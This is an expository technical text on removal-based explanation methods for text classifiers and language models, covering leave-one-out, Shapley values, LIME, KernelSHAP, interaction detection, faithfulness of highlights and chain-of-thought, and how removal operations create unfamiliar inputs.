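With two blocks, the Shapley value is the average of the leave-one-out and add-one-in scores, and the interaction term is the leave-one-out score minus the add-one-in score. The last two columns can therefore be computed from these two scores. With more blocks, a difference between the scores still shows that a block interacts with others, but not which ones.

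The prize offer (A) gets 0 and 5 in both the first and the third email, but the log-odds of the text without it distinguish the two cases. In the first email, B alone brings the log-odds up to 3, so it makes up for the loss of A. In the third, B alone leaves them at −2. This check needs no further runs, because leave-one-out has already scored the text without A. For $n$ blocks, scoring in both directions takes $2n + 2$ runs, including one on the full text and one with all the blocks removed.

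Oh's method uses the same three comparisons to give each feature one of six labels: inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated or reversed. It distinguished redundancy from gating about 75% of the time without knowing which other feature was involved. On real datasets, about half of the feature pairs with nearly equal SHAP scores received different labels. Nobody knows yet how well the labels would work on text, where deleting most of a document produces a much odder input than changing a few values in a table row.

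Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, apply both directions to text. They measure how much more likely a model is to give a safe reply than an unsafe one, and record how that margin changes when they remove an instruction from a full prompt or add it to a minimal one. In one test, a user asks for the last four digits of a client's social security number. An instruction conveying urgency lowered the margin in both prompts. Another, about conflicting demands, raised it slightly in the full prompt but lowered it in the minimal one, presumably because it helped only when other instructions were pushing the model toward an unsafe reply. The study covers five hand-made cases and one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so it mainly shows that the check is easy to carry out.

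### Explanations that name a set of blocks

Some methods return a set of blocks instead of scores. One kind, which Martens and Provost used for documents, searches for the smallest set whose removal changes the decision. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because the decision would have been different without those blocks. The other kind searches for the smallest set that preserves the decision when all other blocks are removed.

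The two versions give opposite answers for redundancy and conjunction. In the prize email, a user must remove both sentences to change the label, but keeping either one preserves it. In the locked-account email, removing either sentence changes the label, so a user must keep both to preserve it. A reader who sees both kinds of set can therefore tell the emails apart, but could not do so from their Shapley values.

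Sets that preserve a decision are weak explanations when the decision is the classifier's default. The training email is labeled "not spam", and so is the same text without A and B. The smallest set that preserves the label is therefore empty and explains nothing. A reader would want to know about the training note, which is the smallest set whose removal changes the label.

Finding the smallest set can take many runs. A text of 30 sentences has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and when evidence is redundant, leave-one-out scores can't help a search decide which to try first because they are all zero. Many methods accept an irreducible set instead, meaning that removing the whole set changes the decision but removing only part of it does not. Such a set may not be the smallest. If removing A alone changes the decision, and so does removing B and C together but not either one alone, then {A} and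 {B, C} are both irreducible, even though {B, C} is larger.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, extend the idea to models that write text. A second program classifies the text, for example as positive or negative in tone. Because the same prompt can produce different texts, they run each version of the prompt several times and find which parts must be removed for the average result to cross a threshold. When they gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, the average sentiment was negative. Without "horrible" it was positive, although some of the stories were still grim.

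Their algorithm masks each part of the prompt alone and records as an explanation any part whose masking crosses the threshold. It then tries combinations of the remaining parts, smallest first, until it has five explanations or 60 seconds have passed. For the political leaning and toxicity of the output, the explanations averaged between 1.04 and 1.15 words, so a single word was usually enough. For sentiment, where the blocks were sentences, they averaged about 2.2 sentences, so in many cases masking any one sentence in the set would not have changed the outcome. Those sentences may have been redundant, or each may have contributed only part of the effect. The averages may also be too low, because the search may run out of time before it reaches larger combinations.

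### LIME and KernelSHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It estimates scores for all the blocks together from many random removals:

1. Split the text into blocks and choose the class to explain.
2. Make many altered copies of the text, each with a random selection of blocks removed.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy is more similar to the original.
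5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which blocks are present.
6. Report the coefficients of the linear model as the blocks' scores, often after limiting the model to a small number of blocks.

If $z_i$ is 1 when block $i$ is present and 0 when it is missing, step 5 finds the numbers $w_0, \dots, w_n$ that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i\Bigr)^2$$

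where $f(z)$ is the classifier's score and $\pi(z)$ is the weight of the copy.

LIME's scores depend heavily on its weights when blocks interact. With equal weights on all four versions of each email, the best-fitting model gives every sentence 2.5 in both the prize email and the locked-account email. If the full text instead has a weight of 1, the versions with one sentence missing have a weight of 0.5, and the version with both missing has a weight of 0.1, each sentence gets 1.0 in the prize email and 4.0 in the locked-account email. These scores lie between the Shapley values and the leave-one-out scores of 0 and 5. The more the weights favour texts close to the original, the more LIME behaves like leave-one-out, which fails to detect redundancy.

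KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017 as part of SHAP, uses the same kind of regression with a particular set of weights. A copy that keeps the blocks in $S$ has the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The formula divides by zero when all blocks are present or all are missing, so in practice the linear model has to match the classifier's scores exactly in those two cases. With ten blocks, a copy with one block missing has 70 times the weight of a copy with five missing. So does a copy with only one block left, whereas LIME would give it very little weight.

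With these weights and every combination of blocks included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey list this among several cases where methods that look different compute the same quantity. Trying every combination takes 1,024 runs for ten blocks and more than a million for twenty, so for longer texts KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

Both methods produce one number per block, and a linear model has no term for the combined effect of two blocks. In the two emails, even the best linear model fitted with equal weights misses each of the four scores by 1.25. A poor fit is therefore a sign that blocks are interacting, but users cannot see it if a tool shows only the coefficients.

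### Three choices behind each method

In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show that 26 explanation methods can be described by three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model output to examine, and how to summarise the results. Some of their examples come from image classification, where a method can blur a region instead of deleting it.

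| Method | How it removes | Which output | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets the part to zero | Prediction | Removes each part alone |
| LIME for images | Uses a default value | Prediction | Fits a linear model |
| KernelSHAP | Uses values from other examples | Prediction | Shapley value |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blurs the region | Prediction | Finds a set whose removal lowers the score |
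| Extremal Perturbations | Blurs the region | Prediction | Finds a set that keeps the score high |

Leave-one-out on text belongs in the first row, but it deletes or masks parts of the input instead of replacing them with zeros. Add-one-in is a separate summary method in the scheme, which includes each part alone. The two kinds of set explanation correspond to the last two rows.

The choices are largely independent, so a user can combine them freely. In a longer version of the paper, *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues build and compare more than 60 new combinations. The redundancy problem concerns only the third choice, so masking one copy of the repeated prize offer instead of deleting it will not raise its score above zero while the other copy is still there.

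The scheme also helps to find out why two tools disagree about a text. LIME and KernelSHAP summarise the results differently, but two software packages may also replace removed text differently, or one may explain a probability and the other a logit. Such details may be why PartitionSHAP did so much worse than MExGen's own version of Shapley values.

### Finding interactions in long texts

A 500-word review contains 124,750 pairs of words and over 20 million triples. Methods that check every combination become impractical at around 20 blocks. Methods from 2025 and 2026 can handle many more blocks because they assume that only a few interactions matter.

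Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find those few without trying every candidate. It removes blocks in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver work out which bits of a message were corrupted. SPEX similarly uses the pattern of changes in the model's output to work out which group of blocks caused them. It handles about 1,000 blocks, and the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of blocks if the other settings stay the same. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for 100 blocks when looking for interactions among up to five blocks.

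Both papers judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output when random parts of the text are masked. The measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in output that the explanation accounts for. In the prize and locked-account emails, the best linear model has an $R^2$ of 0.67, and adding the interaction term raises it to 1. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods without interactions. In one 128-sentence example, its strongest three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

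Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on a puzzle that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, got wrong 92% of the time. A runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model usually answered in favour of pulling it. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the famous version of the puzzle. This is much more useful to a developer than the SHAP result, and the developer could test it by rewording the story.

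ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for an equally good fit. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large group of blocks interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. They therefore train decision trees, which learn this kind of structure well, to predict the model's responses to masked text, and then extract the interactions from the trees. The fit was 15% to 25% better than a linear model's. The experiments used between 4,096 and 16,384 runs for a 256-word review, whereas leave-one-out would take 257. The film review test used only 20 reviews. The method also does worse when a large group interacts but its smaller parts do not.

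Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also train decision trees, but then correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. They report lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, including text and images. The correction helps most with fewer than about 30 blocks. On larger inputs, it can make estimates of interactions worse unless the user runs the model more than 10,000 times.

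A long list of interactions is also hard to read, and none of these papers tests whether people can use one. Working with fewer, larger blocks may help. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) claims that interactions among fewer than ten important segments of text are often enough to explain a language model's output. Testing every combination of ten segments takes 1,024 runs and requires no assumption about which interactions exist. But a user who picks the segments with the highest leave-one-out scores will discard evidence that appears more than once in the text.

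## What it means to be faithful to a model's reasoning

A leave-one-out score measures only how the classifier's output changes when a sentence is removed. Most people who see that sentence highlighted will take it as the reason for the classifier's decision, but the argument from the score to the reason has some weak steps.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, or how well the explanation helps someone reach a goal such as making a more accurate decision.

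An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate program, trained on explanations written by people, that writes a justification for each of a classifier's predictions. Its justifications will sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the classifier did. A judge who relied on one to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend might be worse off than with no explanation.

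An explanation can also look wrong and still be faithful. Suppose a spam filter has learned that spam in its training data often ended with the words "Sent from my phone". A highlight on those words would look like a bug in the software, but it would be accurate, and a developer would want to see it.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness. If people knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation. Comparing highlights with the words that people marked as important has the same flaw, because the model may have used different words. Better decisions by users are also little evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking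 highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, not as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. One such input is enough to disprove strict faithfulness, and they expect every method to fail by that standard. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. A method might be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering. They leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

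### Three readings of a highlight

Suppose deleting "You have won a prize!" from an email lowers the log-odds of spam by 2, and the software colours the sentence red. A reader could take the colour to mean any of three things:

- Dependence: the score would be lower without this sentence.
- Evidence: the filter treats the sentence as a sign of fraud, as a person would.
- Process: inside the filter, this sentence set off the steps that produced the label.

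The measurement directly supports the claim about dependence. The claim about evidence could still be false, since the filter might react only to the exclamation mark. That claim is about how the filter would treat other texts, so a developer can test it without looking inside the filter, by changing the punctuation or rewording the offer. These tests cannot settle the claim about process.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) makes a related distinction between causal and semantic faithfulness. In its example, a variable inside a model is labeled "sports" but also holds information about gender. A score for this variable can correctly predict the effect of changing it, so the score is causally faithful. The label is still misleading, and so not semantically faithful, because a reader couldn't tell from it that gender played a part.

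### From a change in score to a reason

The usual inference from a leave-one-out score runs as follows:

1. Removing the block changed the score.
2. The removal took away only the information in that block.
3. A change in score measures how much the model relied on the block.
4. So the model decided as it did because of the block.

The change in score is the easiest part of the explanation to defend. If the score comes from a few sampled responses, the change may be noise, which more samples would reduce. If the classifier always gives the same score to the same text, the measured change is the actual difference between its scores for the text with and without the removed part. The size of the change also depends on whether the score is a probability or log-odds, and the user can report which one they used.

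It is much less certain that the removal took away only the block's information. Deleting a sentence also shortens the text and may leave a later "it" with nothing to refer to, and texts with such gaps may not have appeared in the model's training data. The user can try several removal operations and check whether the score stays similar. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more principled method, which drops a token's information from the calculation but leaves the text whole. The score then depends on how probable the model's response would be if that token were unknown. By the rules of probability, this is the response's average probability over all the tokens that could have stood there, weighted by how likely each one is. Language models do not report this average directly, because they only predict forwards, one token at a time. The method also doesn't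 remove information that other words provide. In "New ___ City", for example, the missing word is easy to guess.

The repeated prize offer shows that a change in score does not always measure reliance. Deleting either copy alone leaves the score unchanged, but deleting both reverses the label. The underlying assumption is that highlights can be faithful if the parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this assumption to other researchers and do not necessarily endorse it. If reliance is defined as the difference a block makes while everything else stays in place, a change in score measures it by definition, but a score of zero no longer means that the model ignored the block. Removing blocks in pairs, or adding them one at a time, detects some of the reliance that this definition leaves out.

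The conclusion depends on the meaning of "because". When a rail company says that a train was late because of snow, it means that the train would otherwise have been on time, and it doesn't have to explain how the snow caused the delay. If deleting a block changes the label, and the removal itself was fair, then the model assigned the original label because of that block in the same sense. If the score falls but the label stays the same, the block contributed to the score, but the decision did not depend on it. The objection is that many readers take "because" to mean something stronger, an account of how the model reached its decision.

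### Same outputs, different workings

Removal scores alone cannot provide that account. Suppose two filters handle only emails made from the three sentences in the earlier example: a prize offer (A), a link (B) and a staff meeting (C). One filter starts at 1.1, adds 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, and subtracts 0.6 for C, so the full email gets 3.0. The other stores the same scores in a table of all eight possible emails and looks up the right row.

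The two filters give the same score to every email, so they also give the same leave-one-out scores. In general, if $f(x) = g(x)$ for every text $x$, then

$$f(x) - f(x_{-i}) = g(x) - g(x_{-i})$$

for every text and every block. The same holds for Shapley values and interaction terms, and for LIME if both runs use the same altered copies, because all of these methods use only the model's outputs. A highlight on the prize offer describes a step in the first filter, which really does add 2.0 for that sentence. There is no such step in the second.

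Sarpong and Commey list this behaviour among the standard axioms for explanation methods, under the name implementation invariance. The axiom requires that models computing the same function get the same explanation. This is sensible if the explanation is about dependence, but it rules out any account of process that could tell the two filters apart. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, the adding filter and the table reason identically. The word "reasoning" can be used that way, but most people who ask how a model reached its decision want to know about the steps.

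The limit is fairly narrow, because two real classifiers rarely agree on every possible text, and each removal result rules out any mechanism that would have given a different score. For example, a filter that only adds up fixed points per sentence could not produce the scores for the repeated prize offer. A change in score also proves that some route leads from the removed text to the output, but identifying the route and what happens along it requires looking inside the model.

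### Testing scores against the model's internals

Scores assigned to a model's internal features still need to be tested. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) gave SHAP scores to features inside GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, and then changed those features to see what happened. The texts were single sentences from film reviews. They obtained 32,768 features for one layer using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

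They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict sentiment from these features, and computed SHAP scores for each feature's contribution to the probe's output. They then set a feature in GPT-2 to zero or increased it, and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. If the scores identify what GPT-2 relies on, changing high-scoring features should cause large shifts.

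Across 116 features, the size of a feature's average score correlated only weakly with the size of its effect, at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The correlations for direction (whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful") were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

The result for direction is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems. With the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in two samples of sentences. Both samples came from the same dataset, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. The probe's weights alone, which avoid this problem, correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

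Scores for individual sentences are a fairer test. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these scores with the effects of setting features to zero in 100 sentences. The average correlations were still low among features active in the sentence. They were 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction with the linear probe, and 0.08 and 0.09 with the neural network.

In another experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change in sentiment, then checked whether SHAP picked out the features whose activity had changed. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 when they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, but 0.520 when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the missing word did affect the model's output. They suggest that a deletion changes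 many features slightly. SHAP, applied to the edited sentence, may also give little weight to features that became inactive when the word was removed.

The study's SHAP scores explain the probe, while its interventions test GPT-2. A score could therefore be entirely right about the probe and still fail to predict the effect on GPT-2, if the two use different features. The results come from one layer of one small model, and they concern internal features, so they do not measure how faithful word highlights are. They still show why a score on an internal feature needs support from an intervention before anyone treats it as evidence of how the model reaches its output.

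### Classifiers that write out their reasoning

Many large language models write several sentences of reasoning before they give a label. The label then depends on the input text and on the reasoning, and removing a block from the input may change both the reasoning and the label.

Suppose a model sorts support tickets, and a customer writes "I was charged twice". The model writes "The customer reports a double charge, so this is a billing problem" and labels the ticket "billing". The table gives invented probabilities of the "billing" label for each combination of ticket and reasoning.

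| | Reasoning written for the full ticket | Reasoning written for the shortened ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Full ticket | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Ticket without the sentence | 0.97 | 0.20 |

If the user deletes the sentence but keeps the original reasoning, the probability falls by only 0.01, because the reasoning still mentions the double charge. If the model writes new reasoning for the shortened ticket, the probability falls by 0.78. Let $r$ be the reasoning for the full text $x$, let $r_{-i}$ be the reasoning for the text without block $i$, and let $p$ be the probability of the original label. There are then three effects to measure:

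$$\text{direct} = p(x, r) - p(x_{-i}, r)$$

$$\text{indirect} = p(x, r) - p(x, r_{-i})$$

$$\text{total} = p(x, r) - p(x_{-i}, r_{-i})$$

In the example, the indirect effect is 0.53. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.54, well below the total effect of 0.78, because the ticket and the reasoning repeat the same evidence, so when one is removed, the other partly makes up for it. Someone who wants to know whether the label depended on the sentence needs the total effect. The direct effect shows only whether the model still used the sentence itself after writing its reasoning. Models usually write with some randomness, so the indirect and total effects must be averaged over several rounds of new reasoning, which takes much more computation than measuring the direct effect.

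In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) measured direct and indirect effects by adding text instead of removing it. They gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a particular answer, and studied cases where the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. Other researchers had treated such reasoning as unfaithful. To find the indirect effect, Zaman and Srivastava took the reasoning the model wrote with the hint and attached it to the question without the hint.

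When the hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the reasoning had passed on the hint's influence without mentioning it. The direct effect was mostly larger than the indirect effect when the hint gave the answer in the question's metadata, but mostly smaller when black squares marked the suggested answer. Qwen-3-32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, had a negative indirect effect with the metadata hint.

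Zaman and Srivastava conclude that reasoning which leaves out an influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Their sorting of the cases is unreliable, because the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. But their conclusions held when they repeated two of their other tests on reasoning that contained no hint words. For someone explaining a label, searching the written reasoning for a block of the input is no substitute for removing the block and letting the model reason again.

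### Tracing influence through the steps

Some methods score the reasoning steps. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures how important a sentence is by replacing it with one that has a different meaning. The model continues 100 times from that point in its reasoning, with either the original sentence or a replacement, and the final answers are compared. This accounts for what the model would have written next, but it takes a lot of computation.

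In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) keep the written reasoning fixed, which takes much less computation. Their method, AttriCoT, removes each sentence or other unit of the prompt and the reasoning in turn and records how much less likely each later unit becomes. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units, because a single run gives the probabilities of everything that follows. This produces a table of how strongly each unit affects each later one, including the final answer. Wei and colleagues state that these effects within one fixed text differ from effects on what the model might have written, and from the model's internal mechanism.

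They tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of questions. They removed the highest-ranked units, up to a fifth of the preceding text, and measured the fall in the probability of what followed. On school mathematics problems with a version of DeepSeek's Llama-based model, AttriCoT scored 231, a masking method from *Thought Anchors* scored 196, and the best ranking by a prompted language model scored 136. The order was similar in almost all the tests, although the masking method was slightly ahead for one model on logic puzzles. AttriCoT has an advantage over prompting in this test because it ranks units by the same kind of removal that the test uses.

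In the support-ticket example, a table of direct effects would give the customer's sentence almost no credit for the label. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this by following influence backwards through the reasoning. They set negative influences to zero and rescale the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. Then they multiply the influences along each path and add up the products.

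Suppose 90% of the influence on a label comes from one reasoning sentence and 10% comes directly from input sentence B. Suppose also that 80% of the influence on the reasoning sentence comes from input sentence A and 20% from B. Sentence A then gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the credit, and B gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. A method that counted only direct influence would give A no credit.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured the proportion of necessary sentences that received roughly their fair share of credit. With simple sentence removal on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.24 to 0.42. Since people decided which sentences were necessary, Jacovi and Goldberg would count this as evidence of plausibility. Removing the highest-ranked prompt sentences is a more direct check, and the new method beat the old one in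 every such comparison. But discarding negative influences hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz also say that their graph is an abstraction, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. Because the reasoning stays fixed, multiplying influences along it cannot show what the model would have written without sentence A.

### Agreement and validity

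Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, have tried to turn faithfulness into conditions that researchers can check. Their definition starts with a stated set of interventions, such as masking any one word, and a tolerance $\xi$. A set of scores is faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, means that the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance:

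$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the logit and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change that the scores imply. The second, validity, means that the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs.

The definition makes Jacovi and Goldberg's degrees of faithfulness concrete. A method can be faithful for one set of interventions but not another, or within a loose tolerance but not a strict one. Leave-one-out scores perfectly match the effects of removing single blocks, but only because they are defined as those effects. Madsen and colleagues give a stricter definition for models built to be interpretable. It rules out this circularity by requiring the prediction to come from the scores alone, without running the model on the altered input.

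Removing two sentences at once is a real test of the scores. For both the repeated prize offer and the locked account, the sum of the two leave-one-out scores is off by 5 when both sentences are removed. Shapley values of 2.5 per sentence predict the effect of removing both sentences exactly, but are off by 2.5 when only one is removed. Neither set of scores is more faithful in general, so a user has to decide which removals matter.

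The word "reasoning" does not appear in these two conditions. If the interventions change only the input, the filter that adds and the filter that looks up its answer meet the conditions equally well. The stricter definition is closer to a test of the model's process because it also requires the scored variables to be part of the computation that produces the output. Even then, Madsen and colleagues promise only answers to specified questions, not that people can understand the whole model.

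Scores can also agree with a classifier's behaviour without being valid. They might predict exactly how the classifier responds when sentences are removed, but if it was trained only on complete texts, that response may have little to do with how it handled the original.

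## Whether a text with a gap still tests the same behaviour

Researchers call an input unlike a model's training data out-of-distribution. For a classifier trained only on complete texts, most texts with parts removed are out-of-distribution to some degree. If the score falls after a removal, the cause may be the lost information or the unusual form of the remaining text.

Suppose any gap in an email lowers a spam filter's log-odds of spam by 0.4. In the three-sentence email from earlier, the link (B) had a leave-one-out score of 0.5 and the staff meeting (C) had −0.6. Without the effect of the gap, the link's score would be only 0.1 and the staff meeting's would be −1.0. A constant effect would not change the ranking of the sentences, but the real effect probably varies with the position of the gap and the words around it, and the score alone doesn't show how large it is.

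### Five ways to remove a word

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five removal operations. The table shows each one applied to "not" in the review "The film is not funny". The black square stands for the mask token, a placeholder in BERT's vocabulary.

| Operation | What the classifier receives | What the new score measures |
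|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The film is funny" | Its response to the shorter text |
| Mask token | "The film is ■ funny" | Its response when a placeholder fills the position |
| Zero vector | Five positions, with zeros as the vector for "not" | Its response to a vector that belongs to no word |
| Hidden attention | All five words, but the others cannot draw on "not" | Its response when the rest of the text cannot use the word |
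| Sampled replacements | "The film is very funny", "The film is really funny" and so on | Its average response over words that could stand there |

Deleting "not" from "The film is not funny" leaves "The film is funny", an ordinary sentence that the classifier should have no trouble with. It means the opposite of the original, and the large change in score is a fair measure of what "not" does. Deleting "funny" instead leaves "The film is not", which few reviewers would write. Deletion can therefore leave a normal text for one word and a fragment for the next, but a display will colour both scores on the same scale.

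Replacing a word with the mask token keeps the word's position in the text. BERT and similar encoders are trained on this token during pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn to predict masked words. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that pretraining usually masks only 12% or 15% of the tokens. Fine-tuning normally includes no masks, so the model may lose the ability to handle them.

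Hidden attention also preserves the positions. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it on large language models, changing the attention settings so that no position can attend to the hidden token. Like the zero vector, this requires access to the model's internals. Sampled replacements don't need this access, but they do need a second model to suggest the words and a run of the classifier for each suggestion.

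### What readers expect a highlight to mean

Hase and colleagues concede that, for a fixed model, replacing the words did cause the change in score, because nothing else was different. Asking how the model would have responded if such texts had been familiar to it is a question about another model with different training data. They therefore think it is too weak an objection to say that the effects of unfamiliar text and lost information are hard to tell apart.

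In their own objection, Hase and colleagues suggest that readers expect a highlight to show how the model has learned to treat a word as evidence for or against a label. A model learns little about texts with gaps during training, so its response to them depends more on things readers don't expect a highlight to reflect, such as the developer's settings and the model's random initial weights. They call this mismatch "social misalignment", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

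Their clearest example is a BERT classifier that judges the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, so the explanation compares every word with the same input, which never appeared in the task's training data. Suppose two training runs with different random seeds produce classifiers that agree on every real word. Both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. For the mask token alone, the first gives a 0.50 probability of positive and the second gives 0.90.

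| | Score of "superb" | Score of "dreadful" |
|---|---|---|
| First training run | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Second training run | 0.05 | 0.85 |

A reader of the second row would conclude that praise barely affects the classifier's output, although both classifiers process praise in exactly the same way.

In a longer text, the remaining words constrain the classifier's response, so the random seed presumably matters less, though it can still matter. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) cites earlier work in which two classifiers that behaved almost identically but started from different random weights produced different explanations.

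If a company's classifier reacts strangely to gaps, that is a fact about the classifier, and an important one for someone who expects to receive damaged or partly redacted documents. It is much less useful to a person asking why the filter flagged a complete email.

### Which operation disturbs a classifier least

Hase and colleagues tested the five operations on BERT and on RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved training. They trained ten copies of each model on SST-2, which consists of film reviews, and ten on SNLI, in which the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the fall in accuracy. Every operation removed the same tokens, so if accuracy fell further with one operation than another, the difference presumably came from how they altered the text.

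The mask token and hidden attention did best. The better of the two beat the third-best operation by up to 1.6 percentage points for BERT on SNLI and by up to 5.5 for RoBERTa. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than hidden attention. With BERT on film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Sampled replacements were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operation.

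The last result is surprising, because sampled replacements should produce the most natural texts. The new words may express a sentiment of their own. If a replacement model fills half of a negative review with cheerful words, the classifier may reasonably label the result positive. The operation would then score worse on the accuracy test because it added information, even if the text looked normal.

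Accuracy also does not reflect changes in score that leave the label the same. Removing even a fifth of a text is far more than leave-one-out removes from a long document, so the comparison is more relevant to LIME and Shapley values, which remove many blocks at once, than to deleting one sentence in fifty.

### Confident answers to nonsense

An odd text does not always lower a classifier's confidence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same, a procedure they call input reduction. This reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", though one might expect the most important words to remain. The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

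The experiments used models older than BERT for three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, SNLI, and answering questions about a picture. A more thorough search for short remnants reduced their average length to between 1.5 and 2.3 words, and most people could no longer answer correctly. For SNLI pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, human accuracy fell from 76% to 28%, while the models' answers stayed the same by design.

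Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Ordinary training does not teach a model to become unsure when the evidence is gone, so removing a word can have too small an effect as well as too large a one. A low importance score may still describe the model accurately. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" was the first word removed, although the paragraph mentions two teams and nobody could answer the question without the name. The model was ignoring the team's name, so a leave-one-out display would be correct to leave it unmarked.

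The scores for another question are harder to defend, because "advertisement" went from the highest leave-one-out score to the lowest after input reduction removed a single unimportant word. However, input reduction searches for removals that keep the answer, so the texts it leaves are much stranger than most texts with one gap.

Crothers and colleagues found similar behaviour in a newer classifier, which gave the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. They replaced its words one at a time, most important first, with the unknown-word token. Replacing "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability to 71.7%, but replacing "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%. When they deleted these five words instead of replacing them, the remaining word, "words", still scored 94.6%.

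They then compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, again replacing words in order of importance. The table shows the share of texts whose label never changed, however many words were replaced.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 35% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic or not | 9% | 86% |
| Civil Comments, toxic or not | 88% | 94% |
| Tweets about climate change | 5.5% | 14% |

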